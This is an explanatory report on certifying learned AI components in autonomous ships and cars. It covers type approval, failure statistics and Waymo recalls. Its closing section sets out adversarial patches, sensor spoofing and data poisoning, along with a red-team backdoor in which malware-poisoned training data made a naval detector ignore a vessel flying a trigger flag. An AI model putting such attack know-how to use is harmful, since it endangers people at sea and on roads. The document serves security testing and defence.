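# Safety certification of AI components in autonomous ships and road vehicles

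## How ships and road vehicles are certified, and what AI does in them

Safety certification is the formal check that a ship, road vehicle or piece of equipment meets published rules. A public authority, or a private body it has appointed, usually makes the check and records the result in a certificate. A merchant ship needs several certificates before it can trade between countries. A new car model in Europe or Japan needs approval before it can go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars.

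Autonomous ships and driverless cars go through these same systems, but they carry learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To make a camera system recognise pedestrians, engineers feed a program a very large set of labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so an inspector has no full specification to check the program against. The component may fail on a scene unlike those in its training data. Someone may also deceive it by tampering with what its sensors receive.

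Many of the rules predate both risks. *Who Rules the Future?* (Fuhrmann, 2026), a trade-press article on the bodies that certify ships, describes rules built around deterministic systems, such as steel structures and machinery that a surveyor can test against known criteria. For road vehicles, many federal standards suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the official journal of the US government. Old rules can still be useful, though, since a test of stopping distance works just as well when a computer applies the brakes.

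### From sensor to rudder or brake

Engineers usually describe an automated ship or road vehicle as a chain of stages, starting with the sensors: cameras, radar, laser rangefinders, satellite positioning and, on ships, the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. Perception software turns the sensor signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "fishing boat". Planning software predicts where those objects will go and picks a manoeuvre. Control software turns the manoeuvre into a rudder angle and an engine speed, or into steering and braking. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) cites a version of this chain from the University of York with the stages sense, understand, decide and act.

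Learned components are used mostly for perception, because nobody has found a good way to write object recognition by hand. For planning, some cars combine learned perception with a largely hand-written planner, while several developers now train networks to handle most of the steps from camera image to driving path. Control is still mostly conventional. Errors in early stages affect later ones. If the perception system misclassifies a kayak as wave clutter, even a faultless planner can steer into it.

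AI already has many uses on ships. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime* (2026), a proposal to the United Nations agency for shipping (the IMO), lists object classification, collision risk assessment, the processing of distress signals, electronic charts with AI warnings against running aground, and AI analysis of AIS traffic. Barker and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vessel that merges radar and camera data to decide in real time how to avoid collisions. They note that its behaviour can change with the training data, the weather or an unexpected object.

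How much a wrong label matters depends on who or what acts on it. Sierra Noguero's *The work and legal liability of classification societies in the certification* describes the IMO's four degrees of ship autonomy. At degree one, a crew on board uses automated decision support, and at degree four, the ship's operating system makes the decisions. IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a similar distinction for components. Its level A1 covers safety-relevant systems in which the AI can make automated decisions, and level A2 covers those in which it cannot. A radar classifier that labels an echo "fishing boat" for an officer to consider would fall under A2. The same classifier, with unchanged software, would fall under A1 if it were connected to the collision-avoidance system on a crewless ship.

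The software's operational design domain must also be defined before anyone can judge the software. This domain is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which the automated system is designed to work. For a robotaxi, it might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow. For a ferry, it might be a single crossing in moderate seas. Test results apply only to the domain in which they were gathered, and a system's domain can grow. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, observes in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that a small, low-speed deployment in one locality can expand over time to include entirely different capabilities. Evidence from the first year may then be of little use to a regulator assessing the system in its third year.

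### Who certifies a ship

Legal responsibility for a ship's safety starts with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires that country to take the measures needed for safety at sea, and IMO treaties specify those measures. The central treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The flag state issues statutory certificates, which attest that the ship meets the treaty requirements.

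Many flag states lack the staff or technical experience to inspect ships around the world, so they delegate the work to recognised organisations, which an IMO code regulates. These are mostly classification societies, private bodies such as DNV, Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). Their older business is classification, which dates from the 1760s, when marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London began grading ships before covering them. Today a society publishes rules for a ship's design, construction and systems, and issues a class certificate to a ship that meets them. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) estimates in its information paper *Classification societies* (2022) that its members class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade.

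According to the paper, the certificate attests that the ship complies with the society's own rules, but is no warranty of "safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". Before issuing it, the society reviews the design plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the makers of key components, and attends the sea trials. After delivery, the ship is surveyed on a five-year cycle, with annual surveys, a more thorough one about halfway through, and a renewal survey at the end. Each survey combines a visual examination with tests and detailed checks of selected parts. IACS says a surveyor cannot be expected to scrutinise the whole ship or its machinery.

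One limit that IACS lists is that classification generally does not cover design and manufacturing processes, unless the ship type or an optional notation brings them in. This matters for AI because a learned component gets its behaviour from training, which is its manufacturing process. The limit does little harm for a steel plate, since the surveyor can measure the finished plate.

Sierra Noguero writes that the law does not require ships to be classed, though neither ship nor cargo can get insurance without a class certificate. SOLAS is a little stricter, requiring a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a recognised classification society, or national standards that give an equivalent level of safety. An owner can therefore legally avoid class, but the convention makes class rules the normal route, and a ship whose class is withdrawn generally loses its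 statutory certificates for construction and equipment as well. Sierra Noguero also points to a persistent conflict of interest, because the shipowner pays the society that decides whether the ship passes.

### A radar that classifies what it detects

A cargo ship under an EU flag might have a bridge radar that uses AI to tell fishing boats from buoys. SOLAS requires ships of this kind to carry radar with type approval, which means certification of the design before sale, covering every unit built to it. An examiner therefore assesses the manufacturer's design long before a surveyor sees the ship.

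In the EU, that examiner is a notified body, a conformity assessment body that a member state has appointed. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/90/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), the notified body examines the technical design, often together with a representative specimen, and attests that it meets the requirements. These requirements come from IMO performance standards, which define what a type of equipment must be able to do, and from listed test standards. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1975* (2024), since replaced, has a row for each item of equipment with the treaty provisions, the tests and the permitted assessment procedures.

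After the design is approved, the notified body checks production by either auditing the manufacturer's quality system or checking the products themselves. The manufacturer then puts a wheel-shaped mark on each radar and signs a declaration of conformity, as DNV's *Updated Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1434 amending the MED* (2026) explains. Once the radar is on board, surveyors acting for the flag state check that the ship carries approved equipment in working order. They have no reason to re-examine how the classifier was trained to distinguish buoys from boats.

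The notified body was best placed to question the AI, but it had few criteria for assessing it. According to the European Commission, existing IMO standards do not address the quality of the datasets, the underlying model or the conditions for developing the system securely, so notified bodies must either turn the manufacturer away or approve the equipment on criteria that differ from one body to the next. This account comes from a submission written to persuade the IMO to start new work, so it should be read with some caution. The submission's only example of differing criteria is a set of DNV notations for autonomous ships, which are not type approvals. It does not show how many AI radars have been approved or on what evidence.

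The narrower claim, that the standards do not cover this, is easier to believe. The EU revised its equipment list with effect from 31 August 2026, and the changes DNV lists include gyrocompasses, radios and track control systems, but not radar. The European Commission's current text (2026) still sorts radars into categories, which the IMO bases on ship size. A radar could in principle pass every listed test of detection and tracking without anyone examining its classifier.

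### Type approval and self-certification on the road

European cars are approved much as the radar is. A manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one EU member state. A technical service, usually a testing company designated by the authority, tests sample vehicles. The authority then approves the type, and the approval is valid across the EU. Each car leaves the factory with a certificate of conformity, and the authority keeps checking that production matches the approved design. Japan's transport ministry runs a similar system called type designation. The EU and Japan both apply UN vehicle regulations under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply the same regulation accept each other's approvals of vehicle systems.

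In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no official examines the car first. Congress has the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) write those standards. NHTSA (2020) restated its long-held position that the test procedures in the standards are for its own compliance testing, and that manufacturers need not design cars that can undergo them. If a car does not comply or has a safety defect, the agency can open an investigation and press for a recall.

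An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. When a manufacturer in the United States builds one into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, it certifies the car's brakes, lights and crash protection against federal standards. It does not certify the system's camera-based perception module, because no federal standard yet covers the performance of automated driving. NHTSA announced only in March 2026 that it was starting work on one. Some states, including California, require a permit before a car may drive without a human, but no federal examiner has to check the module before the car is used on public roads.

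A car without manual controls gets more attention from NHTSA before deployment because it may break standards written for human drivers, not because it uses a neural network. If it does break them, its maker can apply for an exemption, for example by arguing that the car is at least as safe overall as cars that comply. NHTSA invites public comment on the application, and it can attach conditions to the exemption and change them later as the system develops.

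Otherwise, federal scrutiny comes mostly after a crash. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and the end of 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. The count comes without mileage, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. By July 2026, NHTSA's contact with companies about crash reports, including those on driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. This process can lead to recalls, but it catches a perception fault only after a crash has revealed it.

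In Europe or Japan, an authority would assess the same module in advance, but only as part of the driving system around it, since the module has no separate certificate. A UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, is changing what the authority can ask for by putting weight on the manufacturer's safety case. The United States was among those that voted for a global technical regulation adopted alongside it.

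A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the camera module, the top claim might be that the car detects pedestrians early enough to stop for them anywhere in its operational design domain. Narrower claims about night, rain and partly hidden people support it, each with test results attached, and an assessor can challenge any step in the argument. Barker and colleagues call safety cases the foundational means of showing safety in the nuclear, defence and aerospace industries. The method suits learned components better than a fixed checklist does, because the argument can be adapted to the technology. However, the applicant chooses the claims, so a risk the applicant overlooks will be missing from the safety case unless the assessor notices it.

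### Which texts bind, and two tests of adequacy

Many documents now discuss AI in ships and cars. They differ in legal force, and readers can easily mistake a detailed text for a binding one.

| Kind of text | Ship example | Road example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rule | SOLAS | US federal vehicle safety standards | Every owner or manufacturer in its scope |
| Optional class notation | Autonomy notations from ABS or DNV | None | An owner who asks for the notation |
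| Voluntary engineering standard | IEC 61508, on functional safety | ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars | Nobody, unless a law, contract or authority calls for it |
| Guidance | IMO interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships | NHTSA's interim guidance on exemptions | Nobody |

A class notation is a label added to the class certificate to show that the ship meets an additional set of rules. Voluntary texts can also become binding when a law or mandatory code cites them. The EU equipment list makes test standards conditions of sale in this way, and the IMO's code for autonomous ships, which Barker and colleagues expected to become mandatory by 2032, could do the same for the standards it cites. Until an AI safety standard becomes binding, a manufacturer can ignore it and still hold every certificate that the law requires.

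Two tests help to judge whether a rule covers a learned component. The first is whether the rule names the AI risk (behaviour learned from data or deliberate deception). The second is whether it requires evidence that would reveal that risk. A rule can pass one test and fail the other. According to Barker and colleagues, the British military's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, does not address AI but calls for a robust safety case, which a determined assessor could use to demand test results for a neural network. Other texts discuss AI at length but require only a description of how the company manages it.

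The second test is harder to pass because the evidence has to match the risk. For learned behaviour, the evidence must come from tests on data that was not used in training, including data from the rare conditions in the component's operational design domain. For deception, it must come from tests in which people tried to deceive the component. A car can drive a million kilometres in ordinary traffic without meeting an attacker, so its driving record does not show whether a few stickers on a road sign would fool it.

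## Why learned behaviour is hard to certify

Certification works well for the software in anti-lock brakes. The makers write down requirements, for example that when a wheel turns much more slowly than the car is moving, the software must release the pressure on that wheel's brake within a set number of milliseconds. A programmer writes code for each requirement, and the team records which lines serve which requirement. Testers try wheel speeds just above and just below the threshold. An assessor can then check why any line of code is there and find the code and test for any requirement. These checks give the assessor some reason to expect correct braking in situations that nobody tested.

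ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, turns this routine into a list of evidence that manufacturers who follow it must produce: written software safety requirements, tests of each software unit, tests of the units working together, and records used to control later changes (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*). A manufacturer can produce all of these for a neural network too, but an assessor can learn much less from them.

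### What training changes

Unlike the brake, a pedestrian detector has no full written specification. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, defines an AI model as making inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The labelled training images serve as the specification instead, so any labelling mistakes become part of it. If the labellers skipped everyone half hidden behind a parked car, the engineers have in effect specified a detector that ignores such people.

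Learned behaviour is also hard to trace. An assessor can read the line of code that sets the brake's threshold, but no line in a network corresponds to "person pushing a bicycle". The network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and Nolte and colleagues note that there can be trillions of them. An engineer can trace a requirement to a set of images and then to a test score, but not through the mechanism in between.

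Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. A network's code is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, and a single image runs nearly all of it. Coverage is therefore close to 100 percent after the first test and is a poor measure of how thoroughly the network has been tested. Testers would need to cover the possible inputs instead, but there are too many. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 values, a number with about 3,000 digits. Testing a sample isn't enough either, because slight variations in the input can change a network's output significantly. Nolte and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to assuring what a network will do.

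Relays and circuit boards wear out, so engineers can estimate how often they fail from records of similar parts. Code does not wear out, and a bug gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. ISO 26262 therefore calls for more rigour in software development as the hazard gets worse. Learned detectors fit badly into this scheme because their developers expect them to make errors and measure how often they do. A camera detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Keeping wrong decisions below one in ten million hours would take an error rate of one in 360 billion, which no test set could measure. Most misses do no harm, since the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and the radar may detect the person the camera missed. The detector's accuracy is therefore not a direct measure of the car's danger, and Nolte and colleagues repeat other researchers'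 call for work on how to get from one to the other.

Finally, learned behaviour makes change control harder. When an engineer alters the brake's threshold, they can use the records to trace which requirement, code and tests the change affects, and the rest remain valid. Retraining can adjust all of a network's weights at once. The new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well, and engineers can't find out where by comparing the weights. Where UN rules on software updates apply, manufacturers must assess changes, but for a network this mostly means testing it again.

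Ship auditors face the same difficulties. *VerifAI*, a 2024 study by Stach, Koch and colleagues from Fraunhofer and Germany's maritime agency, found that current audit processes do not cover systems whose behaviour nobody can readily explain. The study looked at 18 AI-based ship systems on or near the market. All 18 relied on ordinary colour cameras, which, unlike radar and AIS, have no maritime standard for exchanging their data.

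One proposal is to audit whether a system works without examining how it works. The manufacturer splits the system into components, describes the inputs and expected outputs of each, and proposes success criteria. The auditor checks the criteria and then runs the components on data that the manufacturer did not use in training. This is a sensible way to treat a component whose workings nobody can interpret, but it makes the audit depend almost entirely on test results.

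### How much failure-free operation is enough

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95 percent upper bound on p, set that chance to 5 percent and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials would be less than one in twenty.

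If each hour of operation counts as one trial, showing a failure rate below one in ten million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. That is more than 3,400 years of continuous running for one ship, or about 170 years for a fleet of twenty. A single failure raises the total to about 47 million hours.

Evidence of safety is a little easier to gather on roads than at sea because there are so many cars. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts US road deaths in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that it is no deadlier than average, an automated fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. At that pace, driving 273 million miles takes a little over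 two and a half years.

The comparison is rough because the national average includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and rural roads at night. A robotaxi on mapped city streets should do much better than that average. Developers can also count more common events, such as crashes with injuries, and get an answer much sooner. They then have to assume that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. That assumption is plausible, but data on minor crashes can't prove it.

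Evidence from development can reduce the mileage a great deal. Salako and Muhammad use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only what the earlier evidence justifies, such as 90 percent confidence that a component meets its engineering target. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that statement and the operating record. For a clean record, and a target much stricter than the failure rate b that the assessor wants to claim, their formula comes down to this:

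n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − a) / a) / b

Here a is the assessor's starting confidence, and the 19 comes from requiring 95 percent confidence at the end. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs about 2.9/b trials, almost the same as under the simple rule, while one who starts at 90 percent needs only 0.75/b. For the road deaths, that is 68 million miles instead of 273 million, so a well-founded belief that the engineers did their job removes the need for about 200 million miles of driving. Requirements, traceability and coverage usually justify such a belief, but a learned component weakens all three.

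Salako and Muhammad also show that confidence in a system can depend on how much detail its failure records contain. In their example, a safety monitor checks each manoeuvre an automated car plans and intervenes if it judges the manoeuvre unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger, but a log may record only that a failure happened. An assessor reaches 95 percent confidence after a long period without failures, then sees one. If the assessor doesn't know which type it was, a finite amount of further failure-free operation restores that confidence. If an assessor with the same initial beliefs does know the type, confidence can drop to zero and stay there, however long the monitor then runs without failure.

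Knowing the type of failure can make the assessor much more doubtful. The assessor's beliefs allowed that a good monitor might be one that never intervenes needlessly and whose rare failures are all missed dangers. One needless intervention rules out that monitor and leaves only bad ones. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the assessor can't see this and is more confident than they should be. This scepticism is deliberately extreme and the numbers are illustrative, and the required running time becomes finite again if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure. Still, a regulator who receives only failure counts can't assume that cautious calculations will make up for the missing detail.

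Even a detailed log can leave the type of failure uncertain. If a monitor triggers the brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation.

### When the record goes out of date

The 3/n rule assumes that p stays the same from trial to trial. A detector might fail once in a million images in clear weather and once in a thousand in fog. If one image in a thousand is foggy, it fails about twice in a million images overall. In a harbour where one image in ten is foggy, the same software fails about a hundred times in a million. Engineers call this change distribution shift, meaning that the data in operation no longer resemble the training or test data.

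Salako and Muhammad deal with this by restricting each assessment to a narrow set of operating conditions, such as city driving on a dry day at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. Evidence from one such set is much easier to defend, but there are many sets, so the clean record in each is short.

The version number matters because a new model may have a different p. On a strict reading, every retraining sets n back to zero. Waymo, for example, released software on 20 August 2025 and first installed a correction to it eleven weeks later. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have covered about 22 million miles in that time. Even with no deaths, that distance would only be enough to show that the rate was below about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, which is twelve times the national average.

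Few engineers would throw away the entire earlier record after each update. Salako and Muhammad cite methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. This is reasonable for most updates, but the release of 20 August shows how the assumption can fail.

### Two cases in which nothing had broken

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some of them had stopped or slowed for such buses and then driven on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August software release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to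 do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car on.

Waymo reported that the sensors were fully functional and that the problem came from the combination of a new prediction method and an old courtesy feature. Waymo did not state in the report whether the prediction method was machine-learned, so the case does not prove a fault in training, but it does show why a change to one component can invalidate evidence about the whole car. Stach and colleagues suggest that a re-audit could cover only the components that have changed. An auditor who followed that advice here might have passed the new prediction method on its own measures without testing how the car behaved around a school bus.

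Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, found the cause in October and installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 violations documented by the Austin school district. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction.

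Later incidents are harder to explain in that way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, covers one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

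In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction was fully in place. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The query is not a finding that the recall failed. Philip Koopman wrote earlier, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall had failed to fully address the issue. The January incident supports this if "the issue" means passing school buses for any reason.

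The number of incidents alone can't show whether the correction reduced the problem. Cars with the faulty release were on the road in large numbers for about two months, and the corrected ones have been driving for much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate per stopped bus has dropped. To calculate that rate, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met. It asked for that number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with an explanation of the software's decision in each incident and a list of every relevant design change since March 2020.

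A second recall, in July 2026, covered 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault.

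Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so their failures come in clusters. A hundred cars passing one set of cones are therefore far from a hundred independent trials, and a fleet's mileage can make its record look stronger than it is.

### The case for assessing behaviour instead

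None of the recall reports identifies a neural network as the cause, which is consistent with Nolte and colleagues' view that machine learning is not the only thing that breaks the Vee, the standard diagram of safety engineering. In the Vee, requirements go down one side and tests come up the other, with each test matched to a requirement. Koopman has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". Nolte and colleagues reply that a car on a public road will meet situations no developer foresaw, even if people wrote every line of its software by hand. They would start from what the vehicle should do in each situation, analyse the hazards without regard to the technology, and only then derive requirements for the AI.

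In the worked example, a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked cars. The developers have failed to specify that hidden areas may contain people, so the car drives too fast to stop. A hand-written planner would have the same flaw. If the planner or the perception system is a neural network, the analysis also requires its training data to include labelled hidden areas. A test of behaviour has the practical advantage that it applies whether or not a system legally counts as AI. Legal definitions vary, and the one in the EU's AI Act is so broad that a complicated set of hand-written rules might fall under it.

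Waymo's flood recall fits this view well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that met deep water on a 40 mph road in April 2026. The car detected the water and slowed down, but wrongly kept going. Anyone who had asked what the car should do at a flooded lane could have found the problem without knowing how the software worked. Waymo's interim remedy did not depend on the software's design either. It narrowed the operational design domain to exclude places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The school bus incident of 12 January fits even better, because a person gave the wrong answer, which no examination of a neural network would have caught.

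The argument is weaker where perception fails. Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software in 105 vehicles in July 2026 after one drove into a fire scene behind heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Developers can learn from an analysis of behaviour that the car must recognise smoke, but an assessor still won't know how reliably a trained detector will recognise smoke that looks different from the smoke in its training images. Nolte and colleagues accept that datasets, robustness and networks that people can't interpret raise problems of their own, and that nobody has settled how to turn a safety goal for the car into a pass mark for a component. Their hypothetical example requires labelled hidden areas but doesn't specify a number of images or an acceptable error rate.

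So certification should start with the behaviour of the whole system, and the legal requirement should probably apply at that level too, but evidence about the learned parts is still needed. A regulator could require every software release to pass the same set of driving tests, including some with stopped school buses. Such a test might have caught the problem in the August 2025 release, but only if it had reproduced the circumstances in which the software calculated that the car was in the bus's way. An engineer can read the code for a hand-written rule and work out which circumstances matter, whereas testers of a network have to vary the scene and hope to come across them, and an attacker can look for the ones they missed.

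## Adversarial attacks on perception and what tests have shown

Researchers have published dozens of ways to deceive the perception software of automated vehicles. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles and sorts them into 20 methods. It is useful for a certifier to know what the attacker has to control in each method, because this largely determines who could carry it out and what would stop them.

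### What the attacker has to control

An attacker can alter the camera image before the network receives it, changing each pixel too little for a person to notice. This requires access to the data passing between the camera and the computer. Someone with that access to a ship or car could often take over the controls by simpler means.

An attacker can use a printed patch without any access to the vehicle. The patch can be a sticker on a road sign, a poster on a wall or a pattern on a T-shirt, which the camera captures as part of the scene. It must work from many distances and angles and in changing light, and passers-by can see it.

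In a spoofing attack, the attacker aims a transmitter at a sensor and sends it false signals. A laser can add false points to the measurements of a lidar, the laser rangefinder on many automated cars, or hide real objects from it. Radio signals can do the same to radar, and can give a satellite-navigation receiver a false position. The attacker needs suitable equipment and has to keep it pointed at a moving target.

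Poisoning happens before anyone installs the software. The attacker changes some of the images or labels the network will learn from, either by getting into the developer's files or by tampering with a public dataset that the developer downloads. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the trained network behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker comes into view.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and weights, while in a black-box attack they can at most observe its responses. An attacker without the weights can design a patch on a similar network and hope it also works on the target. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, and that lidar and radar attacks mostly assumed white-box knowledge.

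### The search for the worst small change

The attacker's problem with small input changes has a standard form:

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and δ (delta) is the list of changes the attacker adds to them. The network f has weights θ (theta), and y is the correct answer, for example "pedestrian". L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. Each δᵢ is the change to one pixel value, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed, set low enough that the image still looks the same to a person.

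Training and attacking are closely related. A developer holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large, often with the same mathematical tools. One quick approximate solution is:

δ = ε × sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The formula changes every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss.

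A rough calculation shows why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose the loss rises by about the same amount, g, per unit of change in each of n pixel values. If an attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the total rise is about n × ε × g. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it typically changes the loss by only about √n × ε × g. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so the attacker's change has roughly 1,100 times the effect of the noise. Real networks are not this regular, but the calculation explains how a detector can work well on grainy images and still fail on one that looks perfect.

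For a patch, the attacker has to allow for not knowing where the camera will be. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, write the problem as:

maximise E[log Pr(ŷ | A(P, x, l, t))] over P

P is the patch, and A pastes it into image x at location l with rotation and scaling t. Pr is the probability that the network assigns to the label ŷ, and E averages over many images, locations and transformations. There is no ε because a patch can look like anything. ŷ must be the wrong label the attacker wants. Walter and colleagues describe it as the true label, but maximising the true label's probability would help the detector.

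Poisoning is a nested optimisation problem. The attacker chooses changes to the training data, aiming for a network that passes ordinary tests but fails when the trigger appears. The developer then trains the network on the altered data, which determines its parameters θ.

### Why a failure rate does not cover an attacker

The failure probability p in the 3/n rule is an average over the scenes a vehicle meets by chance. A detector that fails on one image in a trillion and processes ten images a second would run for about 3,200 years on average before failing. But an attacker who finds one of those images and prints it on a poster can cause the failure whenever a car passes.

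The trials are not independent either. A whole fleet may make the same mistake at the poster, as with the Waymo cars at the roadworks, and the attacker can put the poster at the junction where an error would do the most harm.

Safety and security engineers use different measures of risk. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare the two kinds of analysis for a camera-based perception network. The safety analysis rates a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could regain control. The security analysis replaces frequency with feasibility, meaning how hard the attack would be to carry out. For a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road, Pavlitska and colleagues rate the impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get physically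 close. They rate the overall risk as high.

Some weaknesses rank differently in the safety and security analyses. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a network that occasionally reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air as a fairly minor safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker could provoke such errors on purpose. These ratings are expert judgements that more mileage would not improve much, and finding out how feasible an attack is requires trying it.

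### A red-team test on an uncrewed naval vessel

Security specialists call this red teaming: a team plays the attacker, with the owner's permission, and reports what it manages to break. Walter and colleagues, at the University of Plymouth, wrote a framework called RED-AI for doing this to AI systems and tried it on a vessel. Its checklist has five parts:

1. Agree the scope, the rules and how to disclose any vulnerabilities.
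2. Gather information about the model, its data, its suppliers and its sensors, and work out who might attack it.
3. Test the system against evasion, poisoning and attempts to steal the model or its data, and judge how likely and how harmful each attack is.
4. Report the findings and recommend defences.
5. Retest after the fixes, and again from time to time as new attacks appear.

The vessel was Bauza, an experimental uncrewed craft of the Royal Navy and the university. An operator on shore normally controls it over a satellite link. If the link drops, an AI module takes over, and a network checks the forward camera's view. The vessel continues its mission if the view is clear, or stops and waits if the network detects an object. For the riskier tests, the team put the same model on a much smaller craft and kept manual control of its throttle.

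Before attempting any adversarial attacks, the team found that the module had no defences against them, did not screen its input images and lacked backup sensors. The team also found no policy or risk assessment for such attacks. Several software packages used in development had known security holes, though updates would fix most of them and few affected the finished model.

The backdoor attack was among the most effective. The team wrote malware that altered the training, validation and test data, and delivered it on a USB device. Most of the antivirus programs they tried missed it. The poisoned model detected vessels normally until a multicoloured flag came into view, then stopped recognising the vessel carrying it. In a trial on the water, the test craft ran into that vessel. Large, bright patches worked from further away than small or camouflaged ones. Salt or water drops on the camera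 housing weakened both the attack and normal detection.

Stach and colleagues proposed that auditors test learned components on data the manufacturer had not used, but a backdoored model would probably pass because the auditor's images would not contain the flag. The auditor would have to examine how the developer protected the training data, which is part of the manufacturing process that classification generally leaves out. Searching the data for tampering helps only partly, since the Plymouth team's detector found 71 percent of the poisoned images, and 88 percent of the images it marked as poisoned actually were.

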